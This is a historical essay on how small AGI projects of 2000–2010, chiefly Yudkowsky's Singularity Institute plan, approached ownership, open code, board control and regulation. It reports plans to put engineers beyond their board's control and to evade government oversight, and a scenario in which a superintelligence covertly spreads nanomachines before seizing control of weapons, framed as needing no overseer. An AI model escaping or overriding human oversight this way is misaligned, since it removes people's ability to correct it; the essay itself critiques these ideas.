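# How AGI startup builders before 2010 planned to control what they built

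## The small projects of the 2000s and the questions they faced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as people can, rather than just one, such as chess. Between 2000 and 2010 a few small groups tried to build one, and none succeeded. The largest had 130 staff at its peak and collapsed in 2001; the others were far smaller. They argued in public, often with each other, about who should own such a machine, who should see its code, whom to trust with it and when it should run itself. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had far more money, later had to settle the same questions in practice.

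### An unfashionable goal

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that gave the field its name, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel (2007) called most existing work "narrow AI", meaning programs that do only one thing, such as play chess, diagnose disease or prove theorems. They wanted software that could solve complex problems in many domains and that controlled itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Software that controls itself raises the question of when it should start making its own decisions, which doesn't arise for a chess program.

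Another builder, the entrepreneur Peter Voss, emphasized learning. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) wrote that a generally intelligent system need not know much, but must be able to acquire new knowledge and skills by itself and apply them sensibly. His own first target was roughly animal-level intelligence. He also admitted that making a system general weakens it at specific tasks. Deep Blue, he wrote, would not have become chess champion if IBM's engineers had designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients as well as play chess.

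The founders of AI in the 1950s had wanted something similar. Pei Wang, a specialist in machine reasoning who was Webmind's first paid employee, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that the early ambitious projects failed and that the mainstream moved to special-purpose systems during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. In *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations*, Voss (2006) says the pioneers promised results in five or ten years and did not deliver, so AI became "basically a swear word". Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated the goal like a perpetual motion machine, though no known law of physics forbids general AI. Around 40 researchers came to the builders' first workshop, in 2006.

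Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main theorist of the Singularity Institute, thought the field had failed for a deeper reason. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he accused it of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain the mind. He expected intelligence to need many interdependent parts. He had not demonstrated this, and none of the builders had a working general system to support such a view. But it helps explain their confidence, because if the experts had been looking for the wrong kind of thing, a few outsiders with a better design might build general intelligence first.

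Investors objected, more simply, that a thinking machine would earn nothing until it could think. By April 2001, Goertzel wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, proposing a company to build one would get you "laughed out of any conversation with any serious businessperson". In hindsight, he wished for five years of funding up front, as chip designers sometimes get. Nobody offered that, so the projects relied on side products, consulting, gifts and unpaid work.

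### The projects, their people and their money

Webmind was the first of these projects. Goertzel, a former mathematics professor, began writing its software in 1997 and got seed money in early 1998 from the family of Lisa Pazer, one of his five co-founders. The money would last only a few months, so to survive, the company set out to predict financial markets from the news. A *Wall Street Journal* column then brought in wealthy readers as investors, and one venture capitalist pitched the company to acquaintances as the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see. According to Goertzel's curriculum vitae, the firm raised $21 million in all. At its height it had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. It closed on 2 April 2001, after one large investor pulled out and part of a replacement round fell through.

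Within three months, about a dozen former employees had regrouped around a business plan for Cognitive Bioscience (2001), a firm that would sell gene-analysis software built on their AI work. The successor that lasted was Novamente LLC, also from 2001, where Goertzel led a team of 15 programmers and scientists and two sales staff. Most of its income came from consulting, with more than twenty contracts for customers that included US Army intelligence and the National Institutes of Health. Goertzel also lists a 2001 grant of $100,000 from the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation for AGI research. Novamente's plans for teaching a machine values led to one of the decade's longer disputes.

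The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a charity. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky, who was then 20, founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that has benevolent goals towards humans and keeps them as it changes itself. In April 2003 he was still looking for an executive director and for "extremely bright programmers". The investor Peter Thiel became an important donor in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched $100,000 in gifts from others.

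Voss had more business experience than the others. He had built a computer systems company with a staff of 400 and sold it in 1992, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*. On 10 December 2001 he announced a new company, soon to become Adaptive A.I. Inc., and asked for staff, partners and investors. Voss wrote in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (2001) that programmers needed only brains and motivation, not a background in AI. A year later, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (2002), he sought one or two more people in Los Angeles and offered them mainly "equity and satisfaction", with a little cash.

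OpenCog, the last of the group, began in 2008 as a public software project. Its supporters and critics would dispute the reasons for this for years. The Singularity Institute gave a grant, Novamente contributed code its staff had written between 2001 and 2007, and Google's summer programme paid for eleven interns. Goertzel ran Novamente and was also the Institute's director of research. In this small field, he had also written an admiring blurb for Yudkowsky's first long work on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky and Voss both wrote chapters for the book Goertzel and Pennachin edited.

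### The mailing lists

Most of the arguing happened by email. Many members of the Extropians list were libertarians, and its futurists hoped that technology would extend life and enhance the mind. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky described the Extropians list's favourite topics as spectacular technology, "anarchocapitalistic ethics" and policy for the remote future. He also relayed common complaints that the list had too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to act.

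His remedy was a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change they expected to follow. He would vet every member, but his standards would depend on supply and demand. Because the movement had more brains than money, he was ready to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

The SL4 list, which Yudkowsky started in February 2000, became the main venue. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the highest level on a scale he had devised. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, a post of October 2000, that the scale was meant to measure what no longer shocked a person. Someone at level two could contemplate galactic exploration "without turning a hair", and level four took in the Singularity. Moderators kept discussion on advanced topics. In *SL4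 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. Goertzel ran a separate AGI list, more for people with their own designs to discuss.

The readers of these mailing lists were programmers, students, hobbyists, a few academics and a few people with money. Voss recruited from the Extropians list and Goertzel posted his gene-analysis business plan to SL4, so a founder's critics were also his most likely employees and backers. That gave the critics some leverage, though hardly any of them could have stopped a project.

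### Seed AI, takeoff and open source

A seed AI is a program that starts out less able than a person and is designed to redesign itself repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence. For example, a program that is poor at most things but can program a little might rewrite its memory search to run faster, then use the time saved to find a better way of learning. Voss divided the process into two phases. In the first, people code the basic skills that let the system learn. In the second, the system understands its own design well enough to improve it. Humans also learn to improve themselves, he wrote in his 2006 article, but they don't have their own blueprints.

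"Takeoff" is an AI's rise from about human-level intelligence to far above it. A hard takeoff takes hours or days, though the Alignment Forum's *AI takeoff* gives a range of minutes to months. Laboratory staff could leave a program as clever as themselves running over a weekend and return to something none of them can follow. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, according to GreaterWrong's *AI Takeoff*. Aircraft improved this gradually, and rivals and lawmakers could watch each model in use before the next arrived.

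An early argument for expecting a hard takeoff appears in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 post to the Extropians list. The poster reasoned that each gain in intelligence either yields enough extra efficiency to sustain further gains or doesn't. A seed AI should therefore advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where people step in or add computing power.

If each unit of improvement makes *r* further units possible, and *r* stays below one, the gains shrink with every round and their total never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain. At *r* = ½, that limit is twice the first gain. If *r* stays at one or more, the total has no ceiling. This is a fair reason to expect uneven progress but a much weaker reason to expect fast progress, because *r* doesn't measure how long a round takes. The poster partly conceded this by saying that people might watch the "snap"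 in slow motion.

Open source means publishing a program's code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, alter and redistribute it. The Linux operating system is a familiar example. Anyone who dislikes how an open-source project is run can copy the code and continue under different leadership, which is called forking. The builders saw that secrecy had drawbacks. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers had never reused the ideas in EURISKO, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, partly because its source was closed. But Voss, who had a company to protect, left some of his algorithms out of his 2002 paper because they were proprietary.

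### Why a dozen people worried about control

Yudkowsky opens *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) with the case for urgency, writing that "simply, the future of humanity" is at stake. He argues that an AI that can improve itself, add hardware and run on transistors, which are far faster than neurons, may pass the human level very quickly. Safeguards that depend on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false will then fail, and a cautious designer should assume that nobody can restrain it by force.

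If that is right, control has to come early. An ordinary company learns of its mistakes from customers, competitors and courts, and fixes them in the next version. A hard takeoff would leave no time for this, so whatever the programmers had decided or overlooked beforehand would stand. Small projects would have to plan for control too. If a seed AI required a clever design more than a large budget, a dozen people might plausibly build it, and their internal arrangements would bind everyone else. Both arguments depend on the speed of the takeoff, and a reader who expected a soft one could accept nearly everything else and see much less urgency.

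Nothing Webmind was running justified such alarm. According to Goertzel, its engine of some 750,000 lines of code was hundreds of times too slow for anyone even to begin teaching it. It also had hundreds of interacting settings that nobody had managed to tune. The worry came from theory, and it led these groups to take up four questions long before they had anything to control.

These projects differed in who owned them. Webmind's backers could end the project by withholding money, and they did. Voss paid his staff in shares, which made them part owners. A charity has no shareholders, but its donors can also withhold money.

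The projects had to decide who could see and copy their code. At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky planned to make the code open and keep the engineers outside the board's control. Others later defended secrecy for reasons of both safety and profit.

Which people may decide? The candidates included founders, directors, programmers, governments and humanity at large.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Anyone who wants such a machine has to say when the programmers should stop overruling it and how they would know that time had come.

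The answers constrain each other. An owner who publishes the code, for instance, cannot dismiss the people who copy it.

### What survives

Much of this history rests on dated archived posts, which help in checking later accounts, such as those of where the term AGI came from. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it "in 2002 or so", and adds that the researcher Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile credits Voss and others with coining it in 2001. Voss's *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, posted on 23 December 2001, already contains both the phrase and the abbreviation. Goertzel's date is therefore probably a little late, but the post doesn't show whose idea the term was.

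The archives have gaps in important places, and it is now mostly impossible to find out what founders promised investors in private or what they would have done if a machine had worked. Yudkowsky asked members of his 1999 list to treat posts as semi-confidential, and Voss sent his business plan only on request.

Recollections need more careful reading. In an essay written a week after Webmind closed, Goertzel called its engine three-quarters finished, and the company's bankruptcy notice gave mid-2002 as the scheduled completion date. The blogger apenwarr (2008), in *A serious case of JustOneMoreBug*, found the claim hard to believe given the rest of Goertzel's story. The doubt is reasonable, because Goertzel also writes in the essay that he thought the team was almost there in 1999 and again at the end of 2000. His estimate is better evidence of his confidence than of the state of the software.

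Plans also changed after publication. Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000 and marked large parts of it obsolete that September, once the Institute existed and his ideas about AI had changed. The surviving copy dates from April 2001 and includes a note that recasts its strategies as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he then expected.

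## 2000: a plan for open code and engineers beyond the board's control

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, told the Extropians list on 1 January that his book-length plan for reaching the Singularity was open to the public. He had begun the work the previous June, when he remarked in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* that a futurist sees possibilities where a Singularitarian sees goals. The plan set a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon", and proposed to start an industry by developing AI as open source, though no institute or code existed yet.

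In the opening note of the surviving April 2001 revision, Yudkowsky gives up open source for a private research team, but the arguments and design below the note date from the original. The January 2000 announcement included a table of contents, and its headings on patents, leadership, the "open organization" and the board all reappear in the later copy. Individual sentences may have changed, since Yudkowsky revised constantly and had reached version 1.0.2 by 3 January, according to his post *Re: Congratulations Eliezer!*.

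### The deadline

The Extropians used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to rush to develop military nanotechnology and then use it immediately for blackmail or outright attack. He thought nanoweapons would lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely. He predicted that most people on Earth would probably die, and possibly everyone.

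To estimate how long the world had, he gave each technology a date in what he called CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, meaning when it would arrive if work continued at the present pace and nobody intervened. For nanotechnology, he started from a forecast of 2015 by its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, put even odds on 2012, and then moved to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. AI would therefore arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, which was too late, unless someone sped it up. In *Re: Singularity?*, a post of September 1999, he had written that speeding it up took only a desktop computer, a compiler and an excellent mind.

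Yudkowsky also described how to calculate such choices, by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability, adding up the results and taking the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with a probability of 50%, while another gives 20% and 45%. If a Singularity has value *S*, a war does harm *W* and every other future counts as zero, the first action scores 0.5*S* − 0.3*W* and the second 0.45*S* − 0.2*W*, so the second is better whenever *W* is more than half of *S*. He admitted that he never did the sums, but he drew from the method the lesson that what matters is how far an action shifts the probabilities. Because he thought the world was heading for destruction, he did not "think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity that came.

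Yudkowsky based the deadline only on adjusted guesses. He wrote that he found the descent into war hard to visualise and couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. He also thought it equally possible that both fields would move more slowly. Neither the weapons nor the AI had arrived by the end of 2010. But the deadline shapes nearly everything else he proposed, because anyone who accepts it will see delay as a danger in itself, whether it comes from an investor, a patent holder or a worried director.

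### An open core, an industry and a charity

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. He expected a small closed team to use up its money debugging a few simple algorithms. He therefore wanted to publish the core of the AI, which he called Aicore, so that a good idea would bring in programmers as well as give them work. His model was the Web, where a few people wrote the protocols and everybody else supplied the pages. For example, a company might write a module for cash-flow analysis that described how payments and accounts behave. Aicore would supply the general reasoning, and could apply skills learned elsewhere, such as spotting anomalies, to the company's books.

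He wanted an industry because open-source projects grow when people use the software, and he didn't want to rely on programmers' wish to save the world. Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts, which he called a "shiny sparkly minefield", so he chose the duller product of tools that help programmers write and debug code. By his account, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would sell. The tools were also a step towards seed AI, since a program that understands other programs might in time understand itself. Businesses would pay for most of the development, even if they didn't share his goal.

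His schedule began with a new programming language, Flare, which he hoped to release within a year. He expected a first Aicore to do something impressive after two or three years and to have a substantial number of users after four at the earliest, which left six years for everything else. He called all these times wild guesses. The Institute launched Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, according to Timelines.

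Yudkowsky planned for a charity to pay for the prototype, run the servers and eventually rent a supercomputer for what he called the Last Program. A charity could apply for grants and offer donors a tax deduction. He soon had this part of the plan in place. He announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the Institute had become a public charity, and it began taking donations in April 2001. He had budgeted for the work in stages, each to start when there was money for it.

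| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work, a board and the right to apply for grants |
| Short term | Roughly $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Middle term | Roughly $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist and offices |
| Long term | Roughly $100 million to $1 billion or more | The final seed AI project, supporting research and mass publicity |

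He wanted about $100,000 to begin properly, and access to $300,000 so that the work could survive for three years. He warned that these figures might not even be the right order of magnitude. One of his few points of comparison was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that had spent $404,000 in 1997. He thought $10 million might be enough given unlimited time, but that the race against nanotechnology called for ten or a hundred times as much.

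### No investors and no blocking patents

Investors were pouring money into technology companies in January 2000, and Webmind depended on that money. Yudkowsky rejected venture capital, mainly because it would take too long. Founding a company takes years and, by his estimate, fails nine times in ten. He wrote that by the time the company had gone public and its founders could start on the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". He also expected an investor to insist on keeping the architecture proprietary, which would give the project ten full-time developers instead of one and a thousand volunteers. He thought that would probably be a net loss. He doubted that any investor would accept founders who weren't trying to make a profit, however good the returns looked.

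The last of these reasons has held up best. Webmind's backers ended that project fifteen months later. The thousand volunteers never appeared, and by July 2001 Yudkowsky was arguing in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that AI needed a tightly knit team after all.

He had no objection to supporters starting companies alongside the charity and selling technical help with the free software, as Red Hat did with Linux. Projects on the direct path to the Singularity had to be open, but other products, such as programs that teach children mathematics, could be closed.

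Patents could still close that path. A US patent lasts 20 years, so a company that patented an algorithm that every mind needs could block the project until long after the expected war. Yudkowsky's remedy, patentleft, builds on copyleft, under which a programmer keeps the copyright but lets everyone use and change the code, provided that any version they distribute carries the same terms. Under patentleft, anyone who built on Aicore would similarly have to let open-source projects use whatever they patented as a result.

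Suppose a company writes a vision module for Aicore and patents the bare idea of a vision module. Yudkowsky would call this a nuisance patent, because any competent programmer would have thought of the idea. A company has a better case if it paid for years of research and found a new algorithm that every vision module turns out to need. Yudkowsky accepted that under the ordinary morality of patents this company would own its discovery and could shut Aicore out. Patentleft changes this because the company accepted the licence by using Aicore's programming interface in its module. It may still sell the module, and perhaps sue commercial rivals who copy the method. It may also hide the algorithm in compiled code and leave the volunteers to reinvent it. But once the volunteers have the idea, the company cannot stop them from using the algorithm in the free version.

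This would have gone well beyond his precedent, the Mozilla licence, which dealt with patents held by people who contributed code. It would also have bound a company that contributed nothing and only ran its own closed module on Aicore. But a company that found the same algorithm without using Aicore would have accepted no licence and would owe nothing. His fallback for lawsuits that patentleft couldn't prevent was to have programmers overseas write the disputed module anonymously and have each user's installer fetch it from a foreign server. He conceded that the users might still be liable, and he wasn't sure whether he would have to patent Aicore himself to make the licence work.

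Open code also limited the founders' own control. Yudkowsky saw that if the Institute tried to dictate the project's direction, or added licence clauses to do so, the volunteers could fork the code and carry on without it. He warned that maintainers shouldn't mistake their influence for control. He hoped to lead through better engineering. If a software company added private features to Flare to lock in its customers, a modular design would let the project absorb them as optional libraries and take back the lead.

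This might work for a programming language, where a bad branch only inconveniences its users, but it does nothing about a branch that somebody turns into a dangerous mind. Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, had worried in 1999 that a "misguided band of Asimov-law enthusiasts" might build the first AI, meaning people who would rely on fixed rules against harming humans, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity?* that with open source, speeding up your own effort speeds up all the others, which if anything strengthens Brown's point. In the plan itself he said he wasn't worried about inferior AIs built from his published ideas, because anyone bright enough to build one without his help was bright enough to choose their own course. That assumes technical ability guarantees good judgement, as does his scheme for governing the Institute.

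### A board that might lose its nerve

A charity must have a board of directors. In Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" for such a board, the seed AI works and the engineers tell the directors they are almost ready to run it. The directors are donors who thought the Singularity sounded cool but never adjusted to it emotionally. Now that it is real, they lose their nerve, or they start meddling with the design and demand that it include Asimov's laws.

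He expected nearly all the money to come from foundations and rich individuals, so donors might well end up on the board. His main strategy was to find at least one donor so wealthy that "we simply don't have to worry". He had refused investors, but donors would have given him much the same trouble. California law made this worse because, he noted, it let employees hold no more than 49% of the seats, and the two people he most wanted as directors, himself included, would probably both be on the payroll.

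His first answer to who should decide how to program the last AI was "Well, me, of course." He then answered more generally that the decision should go to whoever knew the most about the seed AI, the same person who would decide on any other feature. He accepted that this person might hold the wrong philosophy, because he thought someone who understood the machine intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

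He didn't want anyone, including himself, to hold formal power. In his experience, power was "something that other people use to screw up your life", and he thought concentrating it made it easier for an opponent to seize. He rejected a vote of his own supporters and a vote of the whole planet, because voting would hand the power to whoever decides who the voters are. He argued that the deep questions about the Singularity were engineering questions. If people treated them as political and let supporters vote on the AI's goals, there would be no obvious reason to exclude the government or every television commentator.

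Part of this is right. Whether a goal survives when a program rewrites itself is a technical question, and a majority can be wrong about it, just as it can be wrong about whether a bridge will stand. But understanding the code doesn't tell an engineer which goal to put in, or how to weigh one person's freedom against another's safety. Yudkowsky himself asked who, if the question was political, had given his group the power to decide the fate of humanity. Calling it engineering doesn't answer his question, since people have to live with the result either way.

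His position makes more sense given what he then believed about morality. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, an essay published on the same day as the plan and also revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) recalls a time when he was sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this "probably true". If there are moral facts, and a clever enough machine will find them, then the programmers hardly need to choose its values and should stay out of its way, while a board that demands rules is an obstacle. He later gave up this belief. Timelines places the change between 2000 and 2003, and in December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Without that premise, nothing ensures that the AI will correct a value its engineers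 got wrong.

The same essay contains a reason for directors to hesitate other than timidity. Yudkowsky considered what people might do if they somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, and suggested that they might still share the goal. He thought dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He much preferred a future in which everyone lived, and he raised the case partly to show that one could face it calmly. Still, a donor might reasonably want a veto over an engineer who found that outcome acceptable.

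Yudkowsky granted that the engineers might make mistakes but thought political control worse. Later versions of Aicore were to have a nearly complete set of precautions in their goal system. Outsiders could look for bugs in the open code, but neither they nor anyone else could stop a run. Fear of death doesn't restrain someone who wrongly believes a lethal machine is safe. In autumn 2000, as Yudkowsky was moving away from open source, a mailing-list critic asked in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* why such an urgent goal was best left to a "small huddle of brilliant people" in relative isolation. The critic had earlier compared this to believing that "my nerds are smarter than your nerds", and Yudkowsky had replied that the question was whether they could win.

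### Leaving with the code

Yudkowsky did not think it was enough to write the engineers' authority into the charter. A board without the right outlook could do damage long before the final decision, for instance by stopping all AI research in favour of uploading. As a safeguard, contracts would let the staff resign together without penalty and join another organisation, and the board couldn't keep the code from them because it was open. He also wanted to publish the accounts, including everyone's salary. Staff would have access to records too sensitive to publish, such as lists of contacts at foundations, and could take them when they left, though perhaps only if ten or more of them asked together. Patentleft would also help, because it gave rights to every open-source project, including one started by staff who had left. The board would keep its ordinary power over pay, but the engineers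 could answer "We'll pack up our code and leave" if it interfered badly enough.

The plan reflected an unusual idea of employment. Yudkowsky imagined that Alice, who has money, gives a million dollars to Bob, who has a plan, and Bob hires Carol, who can write an AI. In his view, Carol owes Bob no obedience and Bob owes Alice no gratitude, because each is using the others to reach a goal that all three share. He called this egalitarian and said it remained to be seen how well it would work. An obvious difficulty is that Alice can withhold further funding.

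How much this matters depends on the hardware. Yudkowsky considered three possibilities for the final run: the machines in the Institute's basement might be enough, a supercomputer might be available to rent for a few days for "a couple of million bucks", or no adequate machine might exist. If ordinary machines are enough, the engineers can leave without raising much money. If they have to rent, they need about twenty times what he hoped to start the whole project with, and they would have to raise it without the Institute's name, its standing with foundations or the web address that volunteers know. He acknowledged that they would need at least one major funder, who would then hold the veto he had tried to take away from the board. The supercomputer's owner could also refuse to rent it to them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, but Microsoft, which had plenty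 of hardware, had already offered to take them.

The plan had another weakness that more money would not have fixed. Engineers who left with a copy of the code could not stop the board from using the original. If the board wanted to add a rule that the engineers thought would ruin the AI, they could leave with the code, but the board could hire other programmers, add the rule and run its own version. If half the engineers thought the AI wasn't ready, they could resign, but the other half could go ahead. Either way, the outcome would depend on who ran the program first, which would reward haste, and after a hard takeoff there would be no second attempt. The right to leave would protect people who wanted to proceed from those who would hold them back, but it would not help anyone who thought that everybody should wait.

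### Regulators and the public

Yudkowsky thought that governments, like the board, might interfere with the project, and that it should be able to escape them. He considered an enforceable ban on AI research unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought limits on government funding or rules requiring disclosure were more likely, and he wanted the project to fight such measures and, if they passed, evade them. It should keep copies of its work in several countries and be prepared to move to Australia or even China. As a last resort, it might go underground, with contributors sending in encrypted code under hidden identities.

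Fear of regulation had already changed the technical plan. In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) had hoped to run an AI in 2007 on spare computing time donated by people worldwide, after a press release that didn't use the word "Singularity". He dropped this idea in favour of a rented supercomputer, largely because such a public experiment would be a tempting target for legislators and protesters.

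Yudkowsky opposed regulating even nanotechnology, which he expected to destroy the world. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He also argued that technologists who attacked each other's inventions would all lose, and that a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI. He did favour stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, but this seems at odds with a proposal to publish the core of a seed AI.

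His remaining argument was that people are fallible. He wrote that people with evolved emotions can't trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, and that he himself couldn't know which research would prove necessary. AI's hardware might depend on nanotechnology, for example. This is a serious argument for humility, but it applies to engineers too. If nobody has good enough judgement to decide which technologies to hold back, it is hard to see why a few programmers should be trusted to decide when to start a seed AI.

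Yudkowsky wanted to recruit programmers and rich technologists before the general public. If the project could reach the Singularity without ever becoming a matter of public policy, he wrote, "I think maybe we should", though he doubted that it could. Articles for newcomers could leave out the most shocking ideas, such as a mind that rebuilds the solar system, as long as the writer stated nothing he disbelieved and a reader who later learned the whole story wouldn't feel deceived. He also worried that AI products might cause mass unemployment, and proposed speeding up educational uses and not hastening the uses most likely to displace workers. The developers would make that choice themselves. He published the plan on the Web for anyone to read, but it gave readers no formal way to object.

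The plan's account of the Singularity ends with an AI that has far surpassed its makers. It builds microscopic machines, which reproduce quietly for perhaps a few hours. The AI reveals itself only when there are enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. John Grigg, a list member who admired the plan, quoted this passage in the first days of January 2000 and observed that "taking control of things may upset the powers that be". Yudkowsky replied on 3 January, "I know," and said he was working on a section about it called "The Last Minute", which doesn't appear in the text of April 2001.

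## 2000 to 2001: a private team and a machine meant to need no overseer

On 16 September 2000, when the Singularity Institute was seven weeks old, Samantha Atkins, a member of the Extropians list, wrote in *RE: Goals was: Transparency and IP* that she had heard Yudkowsky no longer believed in open source, and asked where she could read his reasons. She was not one of the Institute's founders, despite the surname. Yudkowsky gave several reasons over the next ten months. They also argued that September about what the finished machine would do, and he described an AI that would eventually free itself from human interference.

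### Why he closed the project

Yudkowsky gave one reason for the change in a note at the head of his old plan. He thought he now understood seed AI better, mainly through a new version of his design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so a team might be able to build one with fewer resources and might not need an AI industry. He replaced the old timetable of languages, tools and products with three stages of a single seed AI, which a private research team would design.

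On 24 September Yudkowsky told Atkins in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that the whole project should cost less than a typical large corporation's work on Y2K, the repair of software that couldn't handle dates in the year 2000. He had once thought in terms of the greatest project in human history, and was glad to drop the idea because he didn't expect to get the largest budget in human history. Forty-one minutes later he added that he could be "big-time wrong". His estimate of the resources needed had fallen as he understood AI better, but for all he knew it would start rising thirty seconds after work began. His caution was sensible, since the low estimate suited an institute with very little money and nobody had yet tested it by building anything.

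The day before, Yudkowsky had given Atkins a different "first reason". He had started to think about how people might misuse a half-finished seed AI, then corrected himself and said he meant the economic fallout more than misuse. He thought humanity would adjust if everyone had to live with the results for fifty years, but a quick Singularity would avoid the episode. He also wanted the simplest route, and had written a few days earlier that "we have to win as fast as possible" and that big, complex strategies were a distraction. He did not argue in these messages that a stranger might turn published code into a dangerous mind, although Billy Brown had raised a similar worry a year before.

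Atkins answered that AI was already causing economic disruption and that pieces of his project would add little to it. She asked what qualified him to decide for everyone which technology should be available, and whether his colleagues would have a say. She argued that publishing the work would let outsiders oversee it and find other uses for it.

By July 2001 Yudkowsky was giving engineering reasons for keeping the project closed. A list member who signed as Reason had asked why the Institute didn't use SourceForge, a website where volunteers work on shared code. Yudkowsky replied that open source works best on things people already understand, and pointed out that Linux was not the first version of Unix. Volunteers also want a running program that does something interesting, and an AI might need a lot of code before it could do even simple things. Reason countered that at least 80% of programming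 time goes into filling in what somebody has already specified and prototyped, so a small team could write the framework, publish it and see who turned up to build the components. Yudkowsky was willing to give isolated pieces to part-time volunteers, but only within a closed project, because he expected that work on the AI itself would require deep understanding from everyone on the team.

The success of Reason's proposal depended on how neatly a mind divides into parts, and neither man had built enough of a mind to know. Eighteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had expected a small closed team to run out of money. He had also relied on public code to let the engineers leave a meddling board and continue the work elsewhere. In a private project the board could keep the code, and he proposed no substitute for that protection in his note.

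### What stayed public

The Institute had little code to hide anyway. In April 2001, publicity for Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI restarted the argument about openness on the Extropians list. Adrian Tymes complained in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* that he had offered many months earlier to help write the Institute's programming language, and that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes. Tymes thought that anyone who wanted to finish a system this complex had to publish notes detailed enough for a stranger to build it. He argued that a designer who keeps everything in his head can fool himself into thinking he has organised it. Tymes had seen the flaws in his own plasma-engine calculator only after he posted it to the list.

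Yudkowsky replied that the Institute had one full-time worker, who had other priorities. Another subscriber pointed Tymes to the SL4 archive, where members had recently discussed an open-source seed AI. Mitchell Porter suggested that impatient programmers start on their own, using *Coding a Transhuman AI* as a blueprint, and write a module that any seed AI would need. He thought the more people who did this, the better. Brian Atkins, a director of the Institute, quoted Porter's advice and also asked for comments on the Friendly AI draft.

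So the Institute published its theory while planning to keep its AI private. It also wanted other projects to adopt its ideas about safety. According to a notice on the website of Foresight, the nanotechnology charity, the Institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to those projects but intended to design and teach the first superhuman AI itself.

The other public part was Flare. *PROJ: Flare* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a programming language in which a program, its data and ideally its state at any moment would all be represented in XML, a standard format for structured text. A single format makes it easier for a program to read and alter itself or other programs. The Institute had no money for Flare, and Yudkowsky hoped that a volunteer in Atlanta would lead the work part-time. Eight days later, *Fwd: flare announcement* (Yudkowsky, 2001) reported that the board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin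 as leader. The public project did not include the AI's mind. In August, Yudkowsky told SL4 that Flare was only a more powerful tool and would not shape the AI (*Milestones for GISAI*, 2001).

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's private team was to build an AI that might become what he called the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. This benevolent superintelligence would run everyone's shared physical environment and stop people from harming each other. Under one rule he suggested, the Sysop would require anyone creating a child to provide enough computing power for that child to live at a reasonable speed until the end of the universe. People could then reproduce as fast as they liked without lowering living standards.

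Yudkowsky had argued for the Sysop in March 2000 against D. den Otter, a list member who wanted to upload his own mind and be at nobody's mercy. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* he asked den Otter to imagine a thousand people who had uploaded themselves. If attack were easier than defence, they would fight until only one was left to own the solar system. But he argued that a thousand times as much matter wouldn't give anyone a thousand times as much fun, so each of them would do better to accept an equal share and a peace treaty. They couldn't trust any human or committee of humans to enforce the treaty, so they would build a machine to do it, and that machine would be a Sysop.

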